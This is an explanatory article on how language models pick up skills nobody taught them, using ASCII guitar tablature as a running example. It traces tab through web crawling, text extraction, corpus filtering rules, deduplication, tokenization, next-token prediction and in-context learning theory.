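# Skills Language Models Pick Up From Web Text Without Being Taught, From Guitar Tablature to Translation

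## What does it mean for a model to have a skill nobody taught it?

A language model is a computer program that takes text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers build one by running it over an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web, and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Some of the resulting models can do things that, as far as outsiders know, nobody set out to teach them, such as translating a sentence or writing out a song for guitar. Guitar music is a convenient example to follow from the web page to the finished model because people type it in ordinary characters and a reader can check it almost character by character.

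### How to read tab and chord charts

Tablature, usually shortened to tab, tells a guitarist where to put the fingers. ASCII tab is the version people type in plain keyboard characters (ASCII is an old standard set of them). Here are two bars, taken from no existing song:

```
   C                 Am
e|---------0-------|---------0-------|
B|-------1---1-----|-------1---1-----|
G|-----0-------0---|-----2-------2---|
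D|---2-----------2-|---2-----------2-|
A|-3---------------|-0---------------|
E|-----------------|-----------------|
```

Each line stands for one string, with the thinnest and highest-sounding string at the top. The letter at the left is the note the string makes when nobody presses it. A number shows which fret (metal strip across the neck) to press, counting from the tuning pegs, and 0 means the string is played open, without pressing it. Hyphens only fill space. Time runs from left to right, so the player starts on the A string at the third fret, moves to the D string at the second, then plucks the open G string, and so on. Numbers in the same column would be played together. The vertical strokes separate the bars, which are the equal units of time in a tune.

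The C and Am above the lines name chords, which are groups of notes that belong together. Here the player sounds the notes one at a time. Only two strings change between the bars. The A string goes from the third fret to open, and the G string goes from open to the second fret. Letters between numbers mark techniques. For example, the `h` in `0h2` marks a "hammer-on", in which the player plucks the open string and then brings a finger down at the second fret without plucking again.

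Guitar tablature is easy to get wrong. Its columns have to line up, so a missing hyphen on the D line makes every later note on that string come early. It also has no strict standard, so writers use different symbols for the same technique and put lyrics and comments in odd places. Most tabs leave out the rhythm, so a player who has never heard the song may not know how long a note should last.

A chord chart holds less information. In the form common on song websites, it consists of the words with chord names typed above them:

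```
C         Am             F               G
Leave the kettle on, I'm walking home tonight
```

The guitarist starts on C major at "Leave", then changes to A minor on "kettle", F major on "walking", and G major on the last syllable. A capital letter alone means a major chord, and a lowercase "m" after it means a minor one. The player chooses the melody, strumming and finger positions. As in tab, spacing matters, because only the horizontal position of "Am" shows where the change to A minor falls.

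### From next-token prediction to a chat model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or a few characters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) built that vocabulary up from single bytes, so the model could assign a probability to any string a person can type, including guitar tablature, without special handling.

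At each position in a text the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training then looks at the token that really came next and scores the model on the probability it gave to that one. The score, averaged over the text, is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one given 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. Training changes the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, also called weights) to reduce the average. The formula is the same for a court judgment and a page of guitar tab, with no term specific to either kind of text.

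This stage is called pretraining, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus. GPT-2's corpus, WebText, came from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had shared through links that earned at least 3 "karma", Reddit's measure of other users' approval. After cleaning, it held about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions. Developers turn a base model into a chat assistant through post-training, by training it further on examples of good responses or rewarding it for responses that people or programs rate highly.

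People mostly find out what a model can do by prompting it, which means giving it a text to continue or a request to fulfil. A zero-shot prompt contains a request without worked examples, such as "write a picking pattern for C and A minor in guitar tab". A few-shot prompt puts examples first, such as several chord names with their tabs, and ends with a chord name whose tab is missing. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the examples affect its output only as part of the text it is given. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) interprets few-shot prompting as pattern completion, which a base model does anyway, and notes that post-training on human feedback particularly strengthens zero-shot performance. Older papers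 can use "zero-shot" more broadly. Radford and colleagues, for example, applied it to any test that left the weights unchanged, including some with examples in the prompt.

### The claim of 2019

When GPT-2 appeared, the usual way to make a system do a language task was to collect examples of it and train the system to imitate them. Radford and colleagues pointed out that ordinary web text already contains such examples. Some English-language articles include a French phrase followed by its meaning, and a page of questions often has the answers underneath.

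Their argument has two parts, and the first is nearly a matter of logic. Suppose a text consists of a question followed by its answer. A system built to answer questions trains on predicting the answer. A language model trains on predicting the whole text, including the answer, so a model that predicted the whole text as well as possible would also predict the answer as well as possible. Real training may not get near that optimum, and in their preliminary experiments on neatly formatted tasks, learning was much slower than with explicit supervision.

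The second part concerns ordinary text, in which the tasks aren't marked off. They speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its corpus "in order to better predict" that text. There was a partial precedent in earlier work by others, in which a model trained to generate Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages.

The results gave the idea some support, though at a low level of skill. On a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on a scale where people score 89, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its summaries were poor. Radford and colleagues prompted for them by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article, and by the standard measure of word overlap the output barely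 beat three sentences picked at random from the article. But the score fell by 6.4 points when they left the shorthand out, which is fair evidence that the model had learned what usually follows it on the web. They judged GPT-2's performance without task-specific training "far from use-able". *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's public announcement, states more plainly that with varied enough text, the simple goal of predicting the next word comes to contain demonstrations of many tasks.

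A year later Brown and colleagues kept the method and raised the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test with no examples in the prompt and 71.2% with examples. A smaller model that had been tuned to answer questions from memory scored 50.1%. But GPT-3 did no better than guessing when asked whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, however they phrased the prompt. They also left open whether a model that sees a few examples learns the task on the spot or recognises one from its pretraining, and they deliberately chose terms that fit either explanation. The answer matters a good deal for guitar tab.

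### Two senses of "emergent"

Researchers often call such skills emergent, which is confusing because the word has at least two meanings in the field. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that it is used both for sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow and for capacities that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. The first usage comes mostly from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Guitar tab is interesting because nobody set out to teach it, whether or not the skill appeared suddenly.

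A skill can be emergent in one sense without the other. Translation, the best-measured case of an untaught skill, improved smoothly with size across the GPT-3 models, although Brown and colleagues stress that their training objective was "not customized or designed for any task in particular". Three-digit addition was also nobody's target, and it jumped: Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. There are abrupt skills that developers did aim at, too. Wei and colleagues list eight-digit addition by models that had trained specifically on writing out the intermediate steps, a technique that helped only from about 40 million parameters upwards. (How abrupt such jumps really are is in dispute.)

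*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses a thought experiment to raise another objection to defining emergent abilities by model size. If people had only ever used large models, they could not compare them with small models that failed, so the definition would give them no reason to call any ability emergent. Yet the abilities would be the same, and whether anyone intended a model to have them does not depend on such a comparison.

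"Not explicitly trained for" can mean two things, which Rogers and Luccioni distinguish in *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about language models. In the strict sense, the model never saw data for the skill, while in the loose sense it may have seen plenty without the developers knowing. They know of no evidence for any emergent property in the strict sense, because nobody has shown for any such skill that the corpus lacked text from which a model could have learned it. They remark that the loose sense would make language models "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

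They mean this to deflate the idea, but it describes the guitar case well. People typed out songs for other people to play, a scraper copied the pages, and training fitted a model to them. If that is where the skill comes from, the data taught it, just as data teaches a model to spell, though nobody intended a model to learn guitar notation. Krakauer and colleagues use a related term, "knowledge-in" emergence, for systems whose structure comes from a complex environment, as opposed to systems like crystals, whose structure arises from many simple parts. They place language models firmly in the first group, and think that "learning" adequately describes most of what people call emergent in them.

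### When is a skill untaught?

If "taught" means taught intentionally, its definition needs conditions that someone could in principle check against what the developers did. A skill seems to count as untaught only if nobody named it in the training objective, selected data for it, or targeted it in post-training.

Everything a base model can do meets the condition on the objective, including its grasp of English grammar, because next-token loss doesn't target any particular skill. Under this condition alone, nearly every ability would count as untaught, so whether a skill qualifies depends mostly on the other two conditions.

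Developers vary in how far they select training data with particular tasks in mind. Radford and colleagues wanted to avoid "making assumptions about the tasks to be performed ahead of time", so they chose pages for WebText by the votes of Reddit users. At the other extreme, an earlier project they cite got its best results by training only on the web documents most similar to its test. GPT-3 falls somewhere between. Its developers favoured sources they thought well written, so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered general web scrape. Choosing sources for quality also determined which skills the model saw most. The developers included more languages as well, so translation is less clearly untaught in GPT-3 than in GPT-2, whose developers had tried to remove pages in foreign languages. Deliberate selection has since become ordinary practice. Rogers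 and Luccioni observe that developers commonly collect, label or synthesise more data for areas where they find a model does badly.

Post-training can also contribute to a skill without targeting it. Wei and colleagues describe models that, after training on a mixture of tasks phrased as instructions, responded appropriately to instructions for tasks outside the mixture. A chat model that writes guitar tab on request might have learned the notation in pretraining and learned to follow the request through this sort of general training. The skill would still count as untaught, though I would say only just if the mixture had included other kinds of music. It would no longer count if contractors had written example tabs for the developer, or if the developer had rewarded the model for playable ones.

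Outsiders can rarely check either of these last two conditions. Developers generally say that pretraining is next-token prediction, but few publish the corpus, and even fewer publish the post-training examples. Even in 2019, OpenAI withheld the WebText dataset when it announced GPT-2, and released only a subset some months later. Rogers and Luccioni consider it impossible to prove that a commercial model with undisclosed data never saw material for a given skill. They add that OpenAI's models could have been trained on the test cases that thousands of researchers submitted to GPT-3, because the company did not exclude such submissions by default until spring 2023.

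People infer that a commercial chatbot's skill is untaught when no developer is known to have worked on it. Models with a public training corpus allow a better check, because anyone can search the text for guitar tabs. But finding tabs would show only that the model had something to learn from. When Rogers and Luccioni wrote, nobody had a method for relating the amount and kind of text in a corpus to a particular model output.

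## How does a page of guitar tab get into the training data, or get thrown out?

Developers discard most of the web text they collect, and written music has several of the features by which they recognise junk. Suppose a guitarist puts a page online with the tab and the chord chart from the previous section:

```
Walking home: picking pattern and chords

Let the notes ring into each other.

   C                 Am
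e|---------0-------|---------0-------|
B|-------1---1-----|-------1---1-----|
G|-----0-------0---|-----2-------2---|
D|---2-----------2-|---2-----------2-|
A|-3---------------|-0---------------|
E|-----------------|-----------------|

C         Am             F               G
Leave the kettle on, I'm walking home tonight

Thanks to everyone who sent corrections!
```

A crawler first has to fetch the page. Software then converts it to plain text, checks its language, filters it with rules and often a classifier, and removes near-copies. It mixes what remains with other sources and splits the text into tokens. The page can be dropped at most of these steps, or it can lose the tab and keep only the prose.

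### Crawling

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. Some companies also crawl the web themselves, and *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) names OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Sites such as Ultimate Guitar hold millions of tab files, according to *DECIBEL* (2020), a work on recognising chords in recordings.

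No crawler fetches everything. Common Crawl describes its data on links between sites as one way to see which sites its crawler prioritizes, and by its measure a single link from a well-connected site can count for more than dozens from isolated ones. A large tab site therefore probably has a better chance of being crawled than a hobbyist's home page. Common Crawl's archive also often lacks a page's scripts and stylesheets, as Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC-Math*. If a site uses a script to draw its tabs, the archived page may not contain them.

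Site owners can refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a small file that lists which programs may fetch which pages. A new rule affects only later crawls. In *I for one welcome our Robot Overlords* (2023), a blogger who had barred Common Crawl's crawler found 40,000 tokens from his site in C4, a corpus Google had built from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. He assumed the crawler had visited before the ban. Barring one crawler also doesn't bar the others.

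### From HTML to plain text

HTML, the code behind a web page, mixes the author's text with menus, adverts and layout instructions. Extraction programs try to keep only the main text, and they can ruin written music while leaving every word in place. If a program squeezes repeated spaces into one, the chord chart becomes:

```
C Am F G
Leave the kettle on, I'm walking home tonight
```

Nobody can now tell where the chord changes fall. The six string lines survive better because they are spaced with hyphens. Even if the line breaks are lost too, a patient reader could rebuild the tab by splitting the text at each string name and stacking the pieces, though the chord names above it would still be out of place.

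Widely used extraction programs differ in this respect. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on Common Crawl pages. Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus, uses jusText, which often dropped whole blocks of computer code, probably because it looks for common English words. FineWeb uses trafilatura, which kept some code but collapsed line breaks and removed indentation. The open corpus DCLM uses resiliparse, which preserved white space better.

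Li and colleagues then trained models of 7 billion parameters on the extracted text. When a fifth of the training data came from pages with tables, the models scored 11.9 on questions about tables if the text had been extracted with resiliparse, 3.7 with trafilatura and 1.6 with jusText. For pages with code, the average scores on a programming test were 25.0, 24.0 and 21.4. A model given ordinary web pages instead scored 22.5, higher than the one given code pages extracted with jusText. The gap between resiliparse and trafilatura on code is too small to mean much, since the researchers could not fully measure how far scores vary from run to run. They did not test music, but tab on the web often sits in the same kind of HTML element as code, one that tells the browser to preserve spaces, so code is probably the closest thing to tab that they tested.

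The choice of program also affects which pages get in. Li and colleagues ran all three versions through the same filters. Only 39% of the pages that survived in any version survived in more than one. For 7.6% of the larger web domains, at least four-fifths of the surviving pages came from a single program. A guitar site could therefore be well represented in one corpus and nearly absent from another built from the same crawl.

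Some newer projects have changed extraction to protect structure, mostly for mathematics. *OpenWebMath* (2023) recovered equations from the various ways web pages encode them. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran pages through lynx, a text-only browser that lays out a page in characters much as a reader would see it, then used a language model to remove the menus. This method would suit tab well, but they applied it only to pages that earlier mathematics datasets had selected. In a close parallel to the guitar case, about 4.3 million of their documents contained computer code, which they weren't trying to collect. Models trained on the corpus got better at programming, and the researchers attribute this to the incidental code.

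*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to decide which parts of a page to keep, then sorted those parts into types such as paragraph, formula, table and code block, with no type for music. Its code blocks scored 0.91 out of 1 when compared with versions that people had prepared, while trafilatura's scored 0.13 and resiliparse's 0.06. The resiliparse score seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but resiliparse often loses the marks that show where a block of code starts and ends, and this probably lowers its score even when the code itself is kept. To save computing, the language model looks at only one page from each group of similarly built pages, about 0.4% of the total, and simple rules apply its decision to the rest. One decision could therefore keep or remove the music on thousands of tab pages.

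### Rules written for prose

To enter an English-language corpus, a page must first pass a language check. FineWeb requires a classifier to score the page at least 0.65 for English, and C4 requires 0.99 from a different program. The string lines in a tab contain almost no evidence of language, so the result depends on the lyrics and comments around them. The check would normally remove a tab for a Spanish song.

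Then come fixed rules. C4's are the strictest on line endings. The paper that introduced it, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), lists them: keep a line only if it has at least three words and ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark, and discard any page with fewer than five sentences. (The Allen Institute's *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives the same numbers, while *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) has them the other way round.) On the sample page, each string line ends in a vertical stroke, the chord line in "G" and the lyric in "tonight". Two lines survive:

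```
Let the notes ring into each other.
Thanks to everyone who sent corrections!
```

C4's filters discard the whole page because two sentences are too few. If the guitarist had written more sentences, C4 would contain the comments without the tab they refer to.

DeepMind took a different approach for MassiveText, the corpus used to train its model Gopher, and many later developers have copied it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes rules that accept or reject a whole page, so a tab can get through intact. One rule requires at least 80% of the words on a page to contain a letter. If the software splits words at spaces, each string line counts as one long word, and the string name at its start supplies the letter, so all six lines count toward the 80%. If the guitarist had typed a space after each string name, each line would count as two words, one of them without a letter, and the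 share for the tab with its chord names would drop to 57%.

A less conspicuous rule does more damage: the average word must be between 3 and 10 characters long. Each string line has 38 characters, and the average for the sample tab is 28.9. Ordinary text on the same page brings the average down. With N ordinary words of five characters each and L string lines, the page passes if

(5N + 38L) / (N + L) ≤ 10, or N ≥ 5.6 L

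A 16-bar song, written two bars to a row, has 48 string lines and needs about 270 words of ordinary text beside it to pass the limit on average word length. A lesson or forum thread may well have that much text, but a bare tab won't. The chord chart passes easily, with an average of 3.6 characters per word. Pages must also have at least 50 words, which the sample page doesn't, and at least two common words such as "the" and "with". *AboutMe* (2024) tested the Gopher rules one by one on pages where people and organisations describe themselves, and the limits on length and repetition affected the largest shares of pages.

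For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues started with the Gopher rules, then tested C4's by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on differently filtered text. The line-ending rule raised scores more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed around 30% of the tokens, so they left it out and kept the rest. They also added three rules that remove a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if duplicated lines hold 10% or more of its characters, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The 16-bar tab, with a line of chord names above each row, has 56 lines that don't end in punctuation, so the page needs at least eight that do to pass the first of these rules. If the page also meets the other limits, the tab stays whole.

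Text extraction can change whether a page passes these rules. In a song that repeats four chords, only the spacing distinguishes one chord line from another, because the chords change over different syllables. If the extraction program reduces each run of spaces to a single space, every chord line becomes "C Am F G". In a chart with 16 lines of lyrics, each with a chord line above it, 15 of the 32 lines (47%) would then be repeats, and the Gopher rules allow only 30%.

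Later corpora have mostly added limits. *FLUX* (2026) keeps the Gopher rules but allows at most 25% white space and 25% characters other than letters and digits. About 90% of the characters in the six string lines are hyphens and strokes. The chord chart is half white space and fails, but with its spaces squeezed it is down to 19% and passes, by which time it is little use to a guitarist. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes rules against too few letters, too many spaces and line breaks, and missing punctuation. *mOSCAR* (2024) drops any block of text in which one character makes up more than 33% of the total, and hyphens make up 82% of the string lines. The multilingual mC4, according to the survey of data selection, requires at least three lines of 200 characters or more. This is what some of the rules do to the music in the sample page, without its title and comments:

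| Rule | Two-bar tab | Chord chart |
|---|---|---|
| C4: line ends in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark | every line goes | every line goes |
| Gopher: at least 80% of words contain a letter | passes (100%) | passes (100%) |
| Gopher: average word of 3 to 10 characters | fails (28.9) | passes (3.6) |
| FineWeb: more than 12% of lines end in punctuation | fails (0%) | fails (0%) |
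| *FLUX*: at most 25% white space | passes | fails (about 50%) |
| mC4: at least three lines of 200 characters | fails | fails |

Some corpora also inherit filtering rules from earlier ones. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) describes the filter of Dolma, the Allen Institute's open corpus, as C4's line-ending rule combined with the Gopher rules. *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb, so it can't recover anything FineWeb threw out.

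As far as anyone has documented, nobody designed these rules to remove written music. C4's developers wanted to remove menus, error messages and code. Penedo and colleagues chose their rules by scores on tests of common sense and school knowledge, which would not fall if a model lost its skill with guitar tab. Still, a model trained only on C4 would see almost no tab, while one trained on FineWeb would see some, mainly on pages where people also discuss it. Two models trained on web text could therefore differ in this skill, though no published experiment seems to have tested that directly.

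### Classifiers, near-copies and the mix

Many developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores pages for quality. GPT-3's developers trained theirs on WebText, Wikipedia and books. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a smaller model on those ratings. Keeping only pages that scored 3 or higher cut the dataset from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. The filtered set had a larger share of text about education and a smaller share about entertainment, film and theatre. A guitar lesson might pass this filter, but a song page probably wouldn't. The classifier doesn't reject everything other than prose, since models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted computer code better than models trained on FineWeb.

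Removal of duplicates matters because popular songs have many nearly identical tabs. The usual method, MinHash, turns the short word sequences of each page into several groups of numbers and treats two pages as duplicates if any whole group matches. If S is the share of sequences that two pages have in common, and there are r groups of b numbers, the chance of a match is

P = 1 − (1 − S^b)^r

FineWeb looks for near-duplicate pages by comparing 14 groups of 8 hashes. Pages that share three-quarters of their word sequences match about 77% of the time, and pages that share half match about 5% of the time. DeepMind ignored white space and punctuation when it compared pages, including the hyphens that space out the notes in a tab. Its filter could therefore treat two tabs of a song with the same frets but different spacing as duplicates and remove one, even though spacing is often the only hint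 of rhythm.

FineWeb removes duplicates only within each of its 96 snapshots. When Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones, and the text they kept there was worse than the text they removed. A tab page that passes the filters can therefore reappear in later snapshots, and a model may train on it many times.

Training data rarely comes only from the web. Gopher trained on a mix called MassiveText, which was 47.5% DeepMind's own web scrape, 28.5% books, 9.5% C4, 9.5% news, 3% code and 2% Wikipedia. Guitar tab would have come mostly from the web scrape, and hardly at all from C4. Developers can also add a source on purpose, as OpenAI did with chess games, which a later section covers.

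### Counting the tabs

No reliable count of tabs in a training corpus seems to exist. The nearest thing is a lookup tool that the Washington Post published in 2023, which covers the 15.7 million websites in C4, according to Search Engine Land's *Search the 15.7 million websites in Google's C4 dataset*. The newspaper used the Allen Institute's re-creation of C4. The tool lists each site's rank, token count and share of all tokens. Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, found the Post's own site in 11th place with 55 million tokens, or 0.04%, and a note-taking forum with 190,000, or 0.0001%.

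A tab site's token count in C4 would be easy to misread, because C4's rules have already removed the string lines. The remaining tokens would come from comments, reviews and the occasional lyric with a full stop. It would be more informative to search both the cleaned version of C4 and the uncleaned version, which the Allen Institute also hosts, for lines that begin like `e|--`. This search would still miss tabs with unusual string names or broken lines.

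Outsiders can't search an unpublished corpus this way. Penedo and colleagues observe that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, which anyone can download, were released without their training data. We can only infer that such a model saw guitar tab, because tab is common on the web and the model can write it.

### What a tokenizer does to six aligned lines

A tab that gets through these steps still has to be split into tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary, like many later ones, was built by merging symbols that often occur side by side. Rows of hyphens are common on web pages, so these vocabularies usually include single tokens that stand for several hyphens.

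A simplified tokenizer could make one token of each unbroken run of hyphens and one of every other character, including the line break. It would turn the sample's six string lines from 234 characters into 74 tokens. The stroke that closes the first bar appears once per line, every 39 characters. Among the tokens, it is at positions 6, 19, 34, 49, 62 and 71, with gaps of 13, 15, 15, 13 and 9. The gaps vary because a line with more notes has more tokens, so the regular spacing that lets a person look straight down a column is lost.

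To work out whether two notes fall in the same column, a model would need to add up the lengths of all the tokens before each note on its line. But the tokens for seven hyphens and for nine are simply two different entries in the vocabulary, and the model has to learn from examples how long each one is. Real tokenizers are less tidy than this one, and may split nine hyphens into eight and one, or join a hyphen to the stroke before it. Chord charts pose the same problem with runs of spaces. (Tokenization is one suspected cause of models' mistakes on FretBench, a test of tab reading discussed later.)

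The order of the notes also changes. The first note a guitarist plays, on the A string, is token 60, while the fifth, on the top string, is token 4. A model that writes tab line by line from the top has to finish both bars of the top four strings before it reaches the first note the guitarist plays.

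## How does predicting the next token turn such pages into a skill?

Many characters on a tab page are hard to predict without some grasp of how tab works. The A-string line of the sample shows most of what there is to learn. A model writing the tab from the top reaches this line after the title, the comment about letting the notes ring, the chord names and four other strings:

```
   C                 Am
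e|---------0-------|---------0-------|
B|-------1---1-----|-------1---1-----|
G|-----0-------0---|-----2-------2---|
D|---2-----------2-|---2-----------2-|
A|-3---------------|-0---------------|
```

### One line, character by character

Real models predict tokens, but single characters are easier to follow.

The first character is the label A, because the lines above start with e, B, G and D, and the A string comes next in standard tuning. A vertical stroke follows, as it does after every label. The third character is a hyphen, which is the safest guess almost anywhere in the tab.

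The fourth character of the line is a 3. A model has to predict both that a number belongs there and which number it is. On the strings above, the notes in the first bar are at characters 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, never two in the same column, so an evenly spaced pattern has only character 4 left to fill. The chord name above that column is C, and a C major chord consists of the notes C, E and G, which are at frets 3, 7 and 10 on the A string. The other strings use only the first two frets, and the player has to hold the whole chord to let the notes ring, so only fret 3 is within reach. Fret 3 also gives the note C, and the lowest note of a chord is usually the one the chord is named after.

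Fifteen hyphens follow, then a stroke at character 20. Between the last note and this stroke there are seven hyphens on the top line, then five, three and one on the next lines, so copying a run of hyphens from another line would put the stroke in the wrong place. The model has to predict the stroke from its position in the line.

The second bar repeats the rhythm of the first, which makes a number likely at character 22. Copying the first bar would produce another 3, but the chord name has changed to Am and the open A string gives the note A, so 0 is the better prediction.

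The key and the title also help predict what comes next. The key is the family of notes and chords that a song mostly keeps to. C and A minor both belong to the key of C major, which makes F and G likely to come next, as they do in the chord chart. The title "Picking pattern" makes single notes more likely than the stacked numbers of a strummed chord. The title of a real song would matter much more, because no rule about chords or hands determines which notes the songwriter chose, and a model can predict them only if it has stored them.

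### Why the layout comes first

Nobody seems to have measured the order in which a model learns these things. A plausible order runs from patterns that appear on almost every tab page and depend on nearby text to those that are rarer or need more information:

| What the model has to track | What the prediction depends on | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| String labels | the starts of the last few lines | almost all tabs |
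| A repeated bar or riff | the same line, one bar earlier | most tabs |
| Equal line lengths | a count of characters | almost all tabs |
| Column alignment | counts on several lines at once | almost all tabs |
| Playable chord shapes | the chord name and the frets on other strings | tabs with that chord |
| Key | chords many lines back | songs in that key |
| The notes of a named song | the title, plus stored knowledge | tabs of that song |

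This order would explain why output can look right before it is musically right. The second bar of the sample has 108 characters, including the closing strokes. A model that copied the first bar would get 105 of them right. It would miss only the two 2s on the G string and the 0 on the A string, which change the chord from C to A minor. The result would look like good tab, but the chord would never change. If the model gave each of these three correct frets a probability of one half, they would add only about 0.02 to the average loss per character over the bar.

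Research on ordinary text fits this picture. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens of held-out text. For a typical token, the loss stayed high, fell over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The timing of the fall was about the same in repeated runs but varied widely between tokens. It was consistent with older rules of thumb about difficulty, such as how common a token is and how much preceding text it depends on. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple tasks in areas such as grammar, logic and mathematics, along with tasks that combine them. Skills appeared in a similar order across models and data mixtures. The researchers could predict much of the learning curve of held-out combined tasks from the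 models' internal representations (R² between 0.68 and 0.84). Translation also seems to begin with copying, as a later section describes.

To make lines equal or align columns, a model has to work out character counts from its tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a similar problem, predicting line breaks in prose with a fixed line width. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model assigned a high probability to correctly placed breaks at every width.

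The researchers found a running count inside the model, built up from the lengths of the tokens. The model compares this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left, then compares that space with the length of the next word. When they replaced the count with one from a different position, the model changed its decision about whether to break the line. Removing the count hurt the model's predictions mainly at line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar internal count in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, although the base model still broke its first line too early about a third of the time.

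Gurnee and colleagues point out that fixed-width lines are common in source code, emails and scanned documents, so a model could learn to count characters without seeing any tab. But tab requires more precision, because an error of one character moves a note into another column, while in prose an error of two or three often doesn't change whether a word fits on the line. When they trained simple classifiers to read the count from an early layer of Claude, the typical error was five characters. Later parts of the model combine several estimates into a more exact one, but it isn't known whether the result is exact enough for tab.

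### A prompt as the start of a document

A model that predicts tab well will write it only if the prompt makes tab a likely continuation. Suppose that one web page in 100,000 contains tab, and that the characters `e|--` appear on half of those pages and on one in ten million others. (These numbers are invented.) By Bayes' rule, a page with those characters is about 50 times likelier to contain tab than not:

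(1/100,000 × 1/2) ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 50

Four characters would then be enough to make rows of hyphens more likely than an English sentence.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that few-shot prompting works this way in general. ("In-context learning" is the usual name for a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt.) In their account, each training document has a hidden "concept" that influences all of it. The concept of a short biography, for instance, makes a nationality likely after a name. To predict a document well, a model has to work out its concept from the text so far. When it continues a prompt, it in effect averages over the possible concepts:

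p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Examples in the prompt concentrate this average on the right concept. With n examples, the evidence for a wrong concept θ relative to the right one θ* is exp(n · r), where

r = (1/n) · log [p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*)]

If r settles at −1, say, eight examples reduce the relative weight of the wrong concept to about 0.0003 of what it was.

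However, a few-shot prompt is unlike most web pages. A biography doesn't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, and few pages list chord names with a bar of tab after each. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the prediction still becomes as good as possible if the evidence within each example outweighs the misleading evidence from the jumps between examples. Their proof assumes that each document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each step.

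Researchers trained small models on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text had only one concept, and also when its tokens followed one another at random. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings the models did better with no examples than with a few, perhaps because the prompt's unusual format misled them at first.

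The models also failed when the prompt came from a concept absent from the training text. This bears on a question Brown and colleagues left open: whether GPT-3 learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one from its training. If models can only recognise tasks, a few examples would get a model trained on plenty of guitar tab to write it, but would not teach the model a newly invented notation.

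Real models may be more flexible than that. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, describes research in which transformers (the type of network behind most language models) also handled kinds of mathematical functions that were not part of their pretraining.

The account's mathematics doesn't fit real models exactly either. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one of its consequences. Suppose a prompt lists the results of coin flips, whose order carries no information. If a model used Bayesian inference, having it generate more flips before predicting a later one should not change the average probability it gives to heads. With Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, this held for short generated sequences, but in some settings the predictions drifted as the sequences grew longer. This is evidence against the strict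 version of the theory, but weaker evidence about whether a model can recognise a tab page, where order carries a great deal of information.

A plain-English request for guitar tab works through the same kind of association in a base model, since the words "guitar tab" often come shortly before tab on the web. Chat models have also been trained further to answer requests, and the theory of Xie and colleagues doesn't cover that training.

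### Removing parallel structures

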